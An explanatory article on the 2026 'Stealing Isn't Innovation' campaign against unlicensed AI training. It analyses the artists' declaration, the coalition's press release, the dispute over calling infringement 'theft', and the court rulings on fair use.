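# The "Stealing Isn't Innovation" Statement: Its Arguments on Theft, AI Slop and American Competitiveness

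## What does the statement say, and who is behind it?

"Stealing Isn't Innovation" is an American campaign against training AI on creative work without permission from the people who made or own it. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of record companies, publishers, unions and authors' groups, launched it on 22 January 2026 with newspaper advertisements and a short public statement. Roughly 800 artists had signed the statement by the end of that day, including the actors Scarlett Johansson and Cate Blanchett, the novelist George Saunders and the band R.E.M. They call what some of the biggest technology companies do with their work "theft – plain and simple" and want those companies to buy licences.

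The companies hold that training on copyrighted work without permission falls under fair use, a doctrine in American copyright law that allows some unlicensed copying. They also appeal to competition with China. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that freer use of copyrighted material would strengthen America's lead over China, and Google made a similar case, according to TheWrap's *Ben Stiller, Aubrey Plaza Among More Than 400 Stars Who Urge Trump*. The Human Artistry Campaign warns that unlicensed training will instead make America lose its lead. The declaration that the artists signed does not include this warning, which comes from a longer press release that the coalition issued the same day. Most news reports treated the two texts as one.

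### How developers train a model, and what they copy

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images or sound, and its output depends on a very large set of internal numbers. Training sets these numbers. To build a language model, a developer first gathers text, much of it by scraping, which means using software to visit websites automatically and save their contents. Some developers have also downloaded books in bulk from pirate libraries. Engineers then clean the collection, remove duplicates and split the text into short fragments called tokens. During training, the model predicts the next token in a sequence, and an algorithm adjusts the internal numbers very slightly to make the correct token more likely. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. Image and music models train on other tasks, such as removing random noise that the developer has added to a picture, but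 their numbers change in the same gradual way.

Developers copy text at several points. The file they scrape or download to their servers is a copy in the ordinary sense. Cleaning the text and cutting it up makes more copies, and loading it into memory makes temporary ones.

The trained model is harder to classify. The Trichordist's *Christopher Nolan, Human Made Human Paid*, a post on a musicians' rights blog critical of AI companies, grants that training changes billions of internal values rather than storing recordings in a folder, and that removing one song later is like removing the eggs from a baked cake. The Authors Guild (2023) went further and wrote that the companies copy texts "into the software itself". That is overstated as a general description, although models can reproduce some passages almost word for word, especially ones that appeared many times in the training material.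 By contrast, Foundation for American Innovation's *Promote the Progress Legalize Learning* (2025) argues that copyright does not cover learning at all, whether "by brains or machines", so the law should regulate only what models put out. That view is easier to defend for adjusting a model's values than for the files on the server.

### Copyright and fair use

An American author gets copyright automatically when they put an original work into a lasting form. Copyright gives the owner the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute the work, and to perform or display it in public. It covers expression, such as the particular words, notes or images, but anyone can use the ideas, facts and style. The owner is often not the artist, since record labels usually own recordings and studios own films, and this matters a good deal when someone pays for a licence.

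Fair use is the broadest exception. A judge who hears the defence weighs four factors that Congress wrote into the Copyright Act:

- The purpose and character of the use. Commercial copying counts against the copier; a "transformative" use, one with a purpose or character different from the original's, counts in the copier's favour.
- The nature of the copied work. The law protects a novel more strongly than a table of facts.
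- The amount copied, and how important that part is to the whole.
- The effect of the use on the market for the original, or on its value.

Judges weigh these factors case by case, with no set formula. AI companies rely mostly on the first factor and creators on the fourth. In a case against the AI company Anthropic, a federal judge found that training on books was fair use but still held the company accountable for taking millions of books from pirate sources. Hogg and Garcia (2026) cite this split ruling to argue against the campaign's slogan in *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic*.

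### The declaration, sentence by sentence

The statement the artists signed has eight sentences and about 130 words, and IP CloseUp's *Celeb and Other Creators Denounce A.I. Theft* (2026) reprints it in full. In the first sentence, they praise America's creative community as "the envy of the world" and say it creates jobs, growth and exports. This economic claim gives legislators a reason to care that doesn't depend on sympathy for artists.

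The signatories then accuse some of the biggest technology companies, many backed by private equity, of "using American creators' work" for their AI products "without authorization or regard for copyright law". The last phrase combines two claims. The companies don't generally say they asked everyone whose work they scraped, so "without authorization" is mostly undisputed. They do dispute that they disregarded copyright law, because copying that counts as fair use needs no authorization.

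The word "using" is also vague. Hogg and Garcia, who work at the Foundation for American Innovation and the consumer group Public Knowledge, make this a central complaint, because the alleged wrong could be the scraping, the training or the output, and each raises different legal questions. The next month, IPWatchdog published *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign* (2026), a defence of the campaign from the side of the Copyright Alliance, an association of rightsholders. It argues that everybody understood the slogan correctly, as support for the principle that willing buyers and sellers should license copyrighted works for training. Most readers probably did take it that way, but it would not help much in drafting a statute.

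In the next three sentences, the signatories say that stealing the artists' work is not innovation or progress but theft, a moral charge made in the language of criminal law. C4SIF's *"Stealing Isn't Innovation" Anti-AI Copyright Propaganda Ad Campaign* (2026), a furious post on a blog that opposes all intellectual property, responds that copying is not theft. Whether "theft" is the right word is a separate dispute.

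The statement then says that "a better way exists" and that some AI companies have already taken "the responsible, ethical route" of licensing deals and partnerships. It ends by saying "it is possible to have it all", meaning advanced, rapidly developing AI together with respect for creators' rights. The signatories claim only that the two are compatible, and they don't give a price or ask for a particular law.

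The signatories also say that they want AI. C4SIF's blogger thought the statement was meant to kill the technology, and both PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* (2026) and TheWrap's *Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett Among 800 Creatives Condemning Big Tech* used "anti-AI" in their headlines. That label describes the mood of some signatories more accurately than the statement itself.

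### The press release

The press release is about five times as long and much angrier. Allegro, the magazine of the New York musicians' union, printed almost all of it as *"Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign launches* (2026). The coalition accuses "profit-hungry" companies of the "illegal mass harvesting" of creative work, explicitly claiming that the practice breaks the law, which the declaration only implies. It predicts damage to American jobs, growth and "soft power", the influence a country gains through its culture. It also predicts that AI-made works will compete directly with the originals, that creators will no longer be able to afford to make new ones, and that the incentive to create will disappear.

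The rest of the statement has no counterpart in the declaration. According to the coalition, the "illegal intellectual property grab" fosters an information ecosystem full of misinformation, deepfakes (AI-made images, sound or video that falsely depict real people) and "a vapid artificial avalanche of low-quality materials", which it calls AI slop. It says this risks "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose quality and variety, and that this threatens "America's AI superiority and international competitiveness".

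The coalition describes two routes to model collapse, several paragraphs apart. In the first, slop spreads until it crowds the data developers train on. In the second, unpaid creators stop producing, and developers have "nothing but synthetic material and slop" left to train on. The first could happen even while human artists thrive, so evidence for one route is not necessarily evidence for the other.

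The press release is also more specific about remedies. It calls for licensing, "a healthy enforcement environment" and a right for creators to opt out of training. It also argues that AI companies have signed many licensing deals, so they must "know the law and recognize the market". It is fair to infer that they recognize the market, but the deals are weaker evidence that they know the law requires a licence. A company may buy one to avoid a lawsuit or to get cleaner data while still believing that it doesn't need one.

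Artists who signed the declaration endorsed a charge of theft, some praise for American culture and a call for licences. The theory about model collapse and the forecast about America's position in AI are in the press release, which they did not sign. The recruiting notice that reached Irish screenwriters through Writers Guild of Ireland's *Human Artistry Campaign* (2026) mentioned threats to jobs, culture and trust but not slop. Individual signatories may still agree with everything in the press release.

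News readers would have had trouble telling the statement from the press release. Sato (2026), in *Hundreds of creatives warn against an AI slop future*, a report for The Verge, correctly attributes the quoted passage to the press release, but the headline attributes the release's warning to the signatories. Engadget's *A-List creatives sign up to fight AI* quotes the statement, then introduces the release's passage on slop with "the group adds". It also quotes a campaign line about Big Tech trying to change the law, which appears in neither text. Complex's *Common, Scarlett Johansson, and More Back Anti-AI 'Stealing Isn't Innovation' Campaign* similarly blends the statement and the release.

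### The argument as a chain

Put together, the two texts make one long argument. Some of its steps are only implicit.

1. America's creative industries bring the country jobs, growth and exports. (Economic; both texts.)
2. AI companies copy creators' work to build their models, without permission or payment. (Factual; both texts.)
3. Copyright law requires permission for that copying. (Legal; both texts.)
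4. So unlicensed training is illegal. (Legal conclusion; implied in the declaration, explicit in the press release.)
5. Taking people's work without permission is theft, so the companies are stealing. (Moral; both texts.)
6. AI-made works compete with the originals, so creators earn less and make less that is new. (Economic and causal; press release only.)
7. Unlicensed training fosters misinformation, deepfakes and slop. (Causal; press release only.)
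8. As human work dwindles and slop spreads, developers run short of good training material and their models collapse. (Causal; press release only.)
9. Model collapse would cost the United States its lead in AI. (Causal and economic; press release only.)
10. Licensing and enforcement would hold these harms back. (Causal; press release only.)
11. Some AI companies already buy licences, so paying is workable. (Economic; both texts.)
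12. AI companies should therefore license what they train on, and the country can have advanced AI and respect for creators' rights together. (Moral and economic conclusion; both texts.)

The moral case and the forecast about American AI are independent. Proof that model collapse never happens in practice would not weaken the charge of theft, and a Supreme Court ruling that all training is fair use would defeat the claim of illegality without changing the danger from slop. The forecast also depends on the claim that licensing would limit the harms, which the press release addresses in a single sentence, saying that licensing and enforcement "help to thwart these challenges".

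### The launch and the count of signatures

On launch day, a Thursday, artists posted the same banner on their social media accounts. The Authors Guild told its members to expect "a visual traffic jam of static" across creators' accounts, with the same message in newspapers and at bus stations. Moiya McTier, the coalition's senior adviser, said in the press release that the static stood for a future "bland and devoid of human creativity". Another image showed the slogan in large black letters over handwritten signatures, with the A and the I of "INNOVATION" in blue. Advertisements ran on the front page of The New York Times that morning and again over the following days, and the paper's morning email also included the text of the declaration.

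Reports of the number of signatories range from 700 to over 1,000, mostly because they date from different times. TheWrap reported that about 700 people had signed when the campaign opened and that the number passed 800 that day. Engadget, Complex and IP CloseUp reported more than 700. IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026) reported nearly 800 individual creators, and Sato reported around 800. Four weeks later, Hogg and Garcia wrote of nearly 1,000 artists. The figure of over 1,000, from the March defence of the campaign in IPWatchdog, includes organisations as well as people.

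### Who belongs to the coalition, and what they stand to gain

The Human Artistry Campaign began nearly three years before its "Stealing Isn't Innovation" slogan. Two trade bodies, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and the National Music Publishers' Association, formed it in 2023, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Human Artistry Campaign*. RIAA's *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023) lists all of the original members, just over 40 groups. They include the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Musicians, the Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers, the News Media Alliance, photographers' and illustrators' groups, and the players' unions of American baseball, football and ice hockey. By May 2025 the coalition had more than 180 organisations in 34 countries.

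Its seven founding principles are broader than the declaration. The third calls for licences for all training material and consent for any use of a performer's or athlete's voice and likeness, which explains why sports unions are involved. The fourth is that governments should not create new copyright exemptions for AI developers. Others call for complete records of what went into a model, labels on AI-made content, and copyright for human work only. The declaration that the artists signed omits nearly all of this.

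Each kind of member has something to gain. Music Business Worldwide's *As AI booms, campaign defending ‘irreplaceable role of human artistry’* notes that the RIAA represents more than 1,600 recorded music companies, including the three majors, Sony, Universal and Warner. Those companies own huge catalogues, which they could license to AI firms if training required a licence. Publishers could do the same. The Authors Guild has proposed a collective body that would license books to AI firms and distribute the fees. Performers' unions want consent and pay for their members, and athletes want control of their likenesses.

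Hogg and Garcia argue that industry groups of this kind have long used copyright enforcement to benefit labels and publishers first, and that the coalition's main business in Washington has been the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create a new property right in a person's voice and likeness. The reply in IPWatchdog was that the campaign concerned training, not deepfakes. That is accurate for the declaration but less so for the press release, which lists deepfakes among the results of unlicensed training. A financial interest doesn't make a claim false, and the AI companies have a larger one on the other side.

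Disputes inside the coalition reveal more about its members' interests. Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026) observed the day after the launch that labels and artists agree that AI companies must pay but disagree about who should get the money. By the autumn the American Federation of Musicians, a founding member, was running its own campaign, *Human Made Human Paid*. The union had sued Universal Music Group, Warner Records and Atlantic Records, alleging that they licensed recordings to the AI music services Suno and Udio without paying the musicians who played on them.

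The New York Times, whose front page carried the accusation, had its own stake in the dispute. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training on its articles, TechSpot reported. The case was still going in July 2026, when the Times and other publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). The recruiting notice described the advertisements as a partnership with the Times, as does *Stealing isn't innovation!* (2026) from Initiative Urheberrecht, a German authors' alliance that backed the campaign. The paper's publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, openly declared his opposition to "the systematic theft of our work by A.I. companies". IP CloseUp noted that it is unclear how much of the advertising space the Times paid for itself.

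### Earlier letters and the fights in Congress

Little in the declaration's wording was new. In July 2023 the Authors Guild sent AI executives an open letter, with more than 15,000 signatures, asking for consent, credit and compensation, including payment for past use. The declaration's second sentence closely resembles a line from an April 2024 letter signed by musicians including Billie Eilish and Jon Bon Jovi: "Some of the biggest and most powerful companies are, without permission, using our work" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). That October Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had resigned from Stability AI over unlicensed training, wrote a one-sentence statement calling it "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works". Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI* reported more than 25,000 signatures, and Publishers Weekly's *Unethical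 AI Training Harms Creators and Society, Argues AI Pioneer* later reported nearly 50,000. None of these earlier passages appeals to American greatness.

The patriotic argument appeared in March 2025, when more than 400 Hollywood figures responded to OpenAI's and Google's proposals to the White House. They wrote that America's AI leadership "must not come at the expense of our essential creative industries", which they credited with 2.3 million jobs and with the country's soft power abroad. Their phrase "the world's most vibrant creative economy", quoted in Japan Today's *Hollywood urges Trump to protect film, TV from AI*, closely resembles the declaration's "the envy of the world". Weeks later, hundreds of news publishers, including the Times, ran advertisements with slogans such as "Stop AI Theft" and "Stealing is un-American", according to beSpacific's *Major publishers call on the US government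 to ‘Stop AI Theft’*. By then, the main elements of the declaration were already in print.

In Congress, the coalition had been fighting over a slightly different issue, whether federal law should override state laws on AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, H.R. 1, with a provision that would have overridden many of them. Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to Senate leaders, objected that the bill would override state rules on deepfakes and the disclosure of training material, and that creators could hardly prove "this theft" without disclosure. The Senate struck the provision by 99 votes to 1, and the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) recalled that vote when supporters tried to attach similar language to the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed, which member unions welcomed in Department for Professional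 Employees, AFL-CIO's *Arts, Entertainment, and Media Unions Applaud Exclusion of AI Moratorium* (2025).

Both of those proposals concerned state law and would not have changed federal copyright. The recruiting notice for "Stealing Isn't Innovation" warned instead that "some in Congress" were considering a copyright exemption for AI training, but it identified no bill. It presented as a model the British musicians, including Kate Bush and Damon Albarn, whom it credited with helping to defeat a similar plan. On launch day, a founding member of the coalition focused on the White House. The Trichordist's *Stealing Isn't Innovation* told readers not to let the "so-called 'AI czar'", the president's adviser David Sacks, sell them a change in the law as innovation.

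## Is "theft" the right word for unlicensed training?

In ordinary criminal law, theft means taking someone's property with the intention of depriving them of it. If someone copies a novelist's book without permission, she still has the manuscript and can go on selling the book, but the copying violates her exclusive right under copyright to allow copies. Lawyers call this infringement, and she may lose many sales or none because of it.

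Theft and copyright infringement also lead to different proceedings. Prosecutors bring theft cases, whereas a copyright owner usually sues for damages. The person who made the copy can argue that it was fair use, a defense that doesn't apply to theft.

### The Elvis Presley bootlegs

Paul Dowling collected Elvis Presley recordings, and around 1976 he and a partner began pressing records of unreleased performances from studio outtakes, film soundtracks and concert tapes. They eventually mailed several hundred packages a week and never paid the owners of the songs. Federal prosecutors charged Dowling with copyright infringement and with violating the National Stolen Property Act, which makes it a crime to send goods worth $5,000 or more across state lines knowing that they were "stolen, converted or taken by fraud". Prosecutors argued that the records counted as stolen because they contained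 songs that Dowling had no right to distribute.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the theory that copies infringing copyright are stolen goods, by six votes to three, in *Dowling v. United States* (1985). Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that infringement "does not easily equate with theft, conversion, or fraud", because an infringer doesn't take physical control of the copyright or wholly deprive the owner of its use. He added that copyright owners never have complete control of their works, since the law allows fair use and, for songs, compulsory licences. He also worried about how far the theory would reach, because government lawyers conceded that it would let them prosecute The Nation, a political magazine, for shipping stolen goods. The Court had just held that the magazine infringed copyright by printing about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs.

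The RIAA, which decades later co-founded the Human Artistry Campaign, had filed a brief asking the Court to uphold Dowling's convictions.

The decision is narrow because it interprets one criminal statute, and American judges read criminal statutes strictly. Blackmun accepted that people may "colloquially" link infringement with wrongful taking. Dowling's convictions for criminal copyright infringement also stood, because he did not appeal them. The case is good evidence against the claim that infringement is legally theft, but it doesn't settle whether artists may call it theft in a newspaper advertisement.

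### Judges and lawmakers who say "theft"

Many judges have called copyright infringement theft, and Copyhype (2011), a blog that defends copyright, collected examples. In a 2005 file-sharing case, Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that deliberate unlawful copying is "no less an unlawful taking of property than garden-variety theft". In the Nation case, decided weeks before Dowling's, the Court quoted a lower court's remark that fair use "is not a license for corporate theft". Congress also put criminal infringement in a chapter of the criminal code headed "Stolen Property", and in 1997 it passed the No Electronic Theft Act.

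That Act followed a failed prosecution. In 1994 prosecutors charged David LaMacchia with wire fraud over a scheme that, according to the indictment described in *U.S. v. LaMacchia*, cost software copyright owners more than a million dollars. The indictment did not allege that he gained anything himself. The government argued that Dowling's case concerned only the stolen-property statute, but the judge dismissed the charge. Congress then widened the crime of copyright infringement to cover such conduct, so the offence is still infringement even though "theft" appears in the Act's title.

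Copyhype's better argument is that ordinary words don't need a statute behind them. West Virginia charges people who steal cars with larceny, and nobody concludes that car theft doesn't exist there. That seems right, and it answers the complaint that the artists made a legal mistake by using the word "theft". The judges' remarks help the artists less, because Breyer was writing about copying that was already "unlawful", and the artists and the AI companies disagree about whether training is unlawful.

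### The moral argument

The best case for calling unlicensed training theft starts from consent. Someone who takes a neighbour's car overnight and returns it with a full tank has still wronged the neighbour, who had the right to decide who drives it. On this view, the AI companies wronged creators by using their work without permission, even though the creators still have the originals, and paying them afterwards doesn't restore their chance to refuse. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), a paper from Sony AI, puts consent, opt-in and control at the centre of creators' demands and treats them as preconditions for compensation.

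Obtaining proper consent is also harder than getting someone to tick a box. Creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) wanted to know whether a company would train on their work and how long it would keep the work. Almost all thought AI was not yet good enough to replace their work, but many worried that it would become so. Someone who agrees to training today might therefore refuse in a few years. A company that copies everything in bulk never lets creative workers agree or refuse.

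The other argument is about labour. The philosopher John Locke held that people own their labour and so acquire a claim to what they make with it. A novelist spends three years on a book, and a company then uses it to build and sell a product without paying her. The Trichordist makes this charge, arguing that innovation creates new value whereas AI companies take existing value from creators. English already uses "theft" similarly in "wage theft". An employer who withholds overtime pay takes nothing out of the worker's pocket, but people call it theft because the money was owed.

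Withheld overtime is theft because a contract or statute entitled the worker to it, but authors are entitled to control only some uses of their work. A reviewer may quote from a novel to attack it, and a rival may study how its author builds suspense, write a better thriller and outsell her. Both use her work without her consent, and hardly anyone would call them thieves. So using someone's work without consent is theft only if the owner was entitled to control that use, and whether this is true of training is still in dispute.

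Supporters of the campaign can reply that no rival novelist copies millions of entire books onto a server to sell a product. That difference is real, and it is a good reason to think authors should have a say over training. But it is an argument for that entitlement, and only people who accept it will find "theft" a fair, if heated, description. Others will think the accusation assumes what it is supposed to prove.

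### Which act is the theft?

Hogg and Garcia object that the advertisement never identifies what was stolen or when. If the wrong is scraping, they argue, the questions concern consent, access controls and data security. If it is training, the questions are whether the use is transformative and whether it substitutes for the original in the market. If it is the output, the questions are how often models reproduce protected material and how to stop that without banning legitimate tools or letting someone own a genre. In their comparison, how a person got a book is a separate matter from whether they learned something from it.

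Suppose a company downloads a novel from a pirate site and trains a model on it. Later, the model answers a user's question with two pages of the novel, almost word for word.

With the download, the company gets a copy it should have paid for, and the novelist loses the royalty on one sale. This looks most like theft in the everyday sense, something like shoplifting from a shop whose shelves stay full. The split ruling in the Anthropic case gives the comparison some support: as the law professor Contreras (2026) summarises it, the judge did not accept the company's general library of pirated books as fair use. (The appeals court for the western states will not, for now, consider whether a later fair use can excuse copying from pirate sites, according to Copyhype (2026).)

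A company can avoid piracy cheaply, however. Anthropic also obtained printed books legally and scanned them, destroying them in the process, as Loakman and Lin (2026) note in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*. If "theft" means piracy, a company that buys one used copy of every novel has stolen nothing. That would probably not satisfy the signatories, because authors earn no royalties on used books and so the novelists would get no money.

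During training, the novelist loses the chance to refuse or to charge a fee, though she loses no copy and, at this point, no sale. She was entitled to charge that fee only if the law requires a licence, so calling this step "theft" assumes that it does. Yet the campaign needs this step more than either of the others, because it is demanding licences for training.

If the model reproduces two pages of the novel in its answer to a user, the company is in a position rather like Dowling's, because it is delivering unlicensed copies of someone's expression to a customer. The novelist's natural claim would be infringement, although the result would depend on how much the model reproduced and for what purpose. "Theft" here would mean roughly what people mean by bootlegging. If the model instead wrote two new pages in the novelist's style, it would copy none of her expression, and copyright would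 normally give her no claim.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, thinks such copying is unlikely. EFF (2026) argues that the more data a developer trains on, the less any single work matters to a particular output. This argument is plausible for an obscure novel but less reassuring for a famous one, whose best-known passages appear all over the web.

Pirating books, training on them without a licence and reproducing them for users are separate acts. A company could buy every book it trains on and block every long quotation, but according to the campaign it would still be a thief if it trained without a licence.

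In a reply to two critics, which IPWatchdog published in March 2026, the Copyright Alliance says that the campaign was about training and that people understood this. That answers part of the objection. A slogan can be clear without being complete, and the declaration does ask for licences and complain about companies "using" work to build AI platforms. But the Alliance doesn't say whether scraping or output would also be theft, or why training without a licence should count as theft. It also applies the accusation to training, the act on which judges have disagreed most openly. In Contreras's summary, one judge held that training a language model was fair use, while another thought that it usually would not be but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs' lawyers had argued their case poorly.

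The Alliance has a stronger argument when it says that, if training needs no licence, independent artists will have "nothing to offer in a negotiation". This is true, and it is a good reason to want a licensing right. But it would be just as good a reason if Congress had never granted that right, so it supports licensing without showing that anyone has stolen anything.

### Theft as a frame

In a 1993 article, the political communication scholar Robert Entman described framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent. He wrote that framing can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and propose a remedy. Calling unlicensed training "theft" does at least the first three. It defines the problem as the taking of what belongs to artists, and attributes it to a decision by technology companies rather than, for instance, to an unclear law or a technique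 that happens to need a lot of text. It also implies a moral judgement that needs no further argument, since nearly everyone condemns stealing.

The statement's proposed remedy fits the word "theft" less well. People generally expect a thief to return the goods and face punishment, but the statement proposes "licensing deals and partnerships" with the companies it accuses. Complete Music Update read it as basically a call for the other AI companies to follow those that already license. The accusation makes sense as a negotiating tactic, because a company that fears being called a thief has one more reason to sign a licensing deal.

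The technology industry prefers the word "learning". If training is learning, then the problem is that outdated copyright law restricts it, and the remedy is an exception for AI. The word prejudges the issue as much as "theft" does, because it suggests a reader in a library and leaves out the copies on the company's servers.

Unlike the claim about competitiveness, the charge of theft also doesn't depend on harm to the country, just as a stolen painting is still stolen if the thief's home town benefits from it.

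The press release, as Allegro printed it, combines two claims, that the "theft" erodes the foundation of the country's entertainment industry and that the "illegal intellectual property grab" threatens the country's superiority in AI. A reader who is indignant about the first may accept the second without examining it. But arguing from national advantage is risky for the coalition, because its opponents can reply that national advantage favours copying, as OpenAI and Google had already done in their proposals to the White House.

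Australian campaigners accuse AI companies of theft without using the argument about national AI supremacy. Global Voices (2026) quotes Erin Madeley, chief executive of Australia's media and entertainment union, on the "Stop AI Theft" campaign. She says the companies take other people's work and sell it as their own, and she calls this "theft, plain and simple", the same phrase the American declaration uses.

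### Earlier campaigns and the charge of "copyright panic"

Rightsholders have made this kind of appeal for decades. In 1981 the British record industry warned that "Home Taping Is Killing Music". From 2004 many DVDs opened with a short film that began "You wouldn't steal a car" and told viewers that downloading pirated films was stealing. Many people in the audience for those campaigns had taped an album or downloaded a film themselves. "Stealing Isn't Innovation" instead accuses some of the richest companies in the world, so most readers can agree with it without feeling guilty.

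*Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (August 2026) describes the history of technology as "rife with copyright panics". Its best example is the videotape recorder, which the film industry compared in the 1980s to the Boston Strangler. It also cites John Philip Sousa's 1906 warning that the player piano and the gramophone would destroy music composition, and portrait painters' fear of the camera. None of these disasters happened, and the brief notes that a video rental market grew up instead. EFF filed the brief in support of Anthropic, which music publishers are suing. It responds to the publishers' argument that AI-made works will flood the market, rather than to the January advertisement.

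This history is a good reason to be sceptical of an industry's predictions of its own ruin, including the press release's prediction that American creators soon won't be able to afford to make original work. It is a much weaker argument against the charge of theft, which isn't a prediction. The video recorder is also an imperfect parallel, because AI companies copy creative work to build their models, whereas Sony didn't have to copy anyone's films to build a recorder.

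The player piano is arguably a better precedent for the artists than for EFF. In 1909 Congress gave composers a right to payment when manufacturers reproduced their songs mechanically, and production of both music and machines continued. But the licence was compulsory, so once composers had allowed one recording, they could not refuse other manufacturers. A similar arrangement would satisfy people who think unlicensed training steals money from artists, but not those who think it steals control over their work.

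### Whether the word persuades people

Experiments on anti-piracy messages give some reason for caution about harsh language. *Psychological Reactance to Anti-Piracy Messages Explained by Gender and Attitudes* (2024), by Kate Whitman, Zahra Murad and Joe Cox, tested messages based on real campaigns on 962 adults. Participants saw one of two threatening messages, a friendlier one that appealed to their sense of fairness towards creators, or no message. The researchers then compared how much film and television participants intended to pirate with how much they had pirated before. The friendly message had no significant effect. One of the threatening messages cut women's intended piracy by more than half but raised men's by 18%.

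Those participants were potential pirates, and the messages were about their own behaviour. A newspaper reader who sees the artists' advertisement isn't being threatened with anything, so the result may be a better guide to how AI developers will react than to how voters will. *Doing More with Less* (2022), a review by Gilles Grolleau and Luc Meunier, is closer to the campaign's situation. They argued that comparing downloads to car theft can seem absurd, and that very rich film stars make poor victims because audiences may feel they can afford the loss. The statement's best-known signatories could provoke the same reaction, although many other signatories are not rich.

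Polls on AI training mostly show the public on the artists' side, at least about permission and payment. Many were paid for by interested parties, and the questions differ a good deal:

- A July 2025 poll for the Human Artistry Campaign surveyed Trump voters. According to Hot Air's *Overwhelming Majority of Trump Voters Back AI Guardrails* (2025), 87% agreed that developers need a writer's or artist's permission before they use "creative works to train for-profit AI models".
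- A YouGov poll of 2,221 British adults, commissioned by Cambridge University Press & Assessment, asked about payment. In InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*, 67% supported making companies pay for the content they had used and 9% opposed it.
- A technology industry association asked British voters whether AI models should be able to "learn from publicly available online content", with blogs and news articles among the examples. CCIA's *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026) puts supporters 14 percentage points ahead of opponents, and 37 points ahead among people who use AI.

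The two British results are compatible. Someone can think that companies should be allowed to train on public material and also that they should pay for it, which is close to the declaration's own claim that it is possible to "have it all". The wording of the questions surely matters too, since "for-profit" and "creative works" push respondents in the opposite direction from "learn" and "publicly available".

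Loakman and Lin's 2025 survey is independent of both industries but not representative, since they recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and most respondents were European. They asked whether AI companies should be free to train on public data without the copyright owners' explicit consent. Among 212 members of the public, 90% said no and 4% said yes. Among 76 AI researchers and developers, 64% said no and 31% said yes. The sample is too small and self-selected for the exact percentages to be reliable. Still, the majority against the practice among people who build AI is striking. It suggests that the artists could find allies there, though a charge of theft might put them off.

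British opinion on scraping doesn't seem to change quickly. YouGov's *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to 'scrape' content* (2024, 2026) asked British adults when AI companies should be allowed to "scrape" publishers' and artists' content to teach models "how to create similar content". It surveyed 5,406 people in 2024 and 9,816 in March 2026. No answer gained or lost more than four percentage points in those 17 months, during which British musicians campaigned loudly on the issue.

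None of these polls compared "theft" with a more neutral word, so they can't show whether the slogan won anyone over. They do suggest that the artists' demands were popular without it. The coalition's own polling also casts doubt on its choice to add the argument about national competitiveness. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that in a survey the coalition commissioned, more Americans supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for their country to lead China in technology.

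## What is the fair-use defence, and how have courts received it?

Training on copyrighted work without a licence is legal in the United States if it is fair use, and the company that copied the work has to prove that it is. Judges have disagreed so far. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that training language models on books was fair use. William Alsup did so in Anthropic's case, in the *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Two days later Vince Chhabria (2025) did so in Meta's case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, but warned that such training would usually be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the defence of a company that had trained a legal search engine on a competitor's material. A judge in New York is now considering the defence from OpenAI and Microsoft.

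### The companies' argument, and the answers to it

AI companies say that training extracts patterns from a work, such as which words tend to follow which others, and that nobody can own those patterns. They rely on older cases about copying for analysis. In the early 1990s the games company Accolade copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own cartridges run on Sega's console. A federal appeals court found that this was probably fair use, because Accolade wanted only the functional parts of the code. Google later scanned whole books without the authors' permission to build a search tool that showed readers short snippets, and another appeals court ruled this fair use in 2015. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), the law professor Matthew Sag draws from such cases the general rule that copying is fair use if it doesn't communicate an author's original expression to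 a new audience, unless it significantly harms the market.

Chhabria rejected Meta's version of this argument even though Meta won. He wrote that people express ideas through word choice, word order and grammar, so a model that learns statistics about them depends on expression. Google's search tool would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish, whereas Meta's model, Llama, needed good prose. Alsup also accepted that Anthropic had picked books for their "good writing". The companies describe the technique accurately, but the patterns come from sentences that people wrote, and both companies had to win on other grounds.

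AI companies' better argument is about purpose. Since 1994, when the Supreme Court considered a rap group's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", judges have asked whether a use is transformative or just takes the original's place. People buy a novel to read it, while a company trains on it to build a program that can draft emails, write code and summarise reports. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Chhabria thought this difference made Meta's use "highly transformative".

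In a brief against OpenAI and Microsoft, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that training is not transformative, and that a transformative purpose wouldn't decide the case anyway. It relies heavily on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's silkscreen portraits of the musician Prince, which he made from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Court held that licensing one of the portraits to a magazine served much the same purpose as her photograph, so the portrait's new look was not enough.

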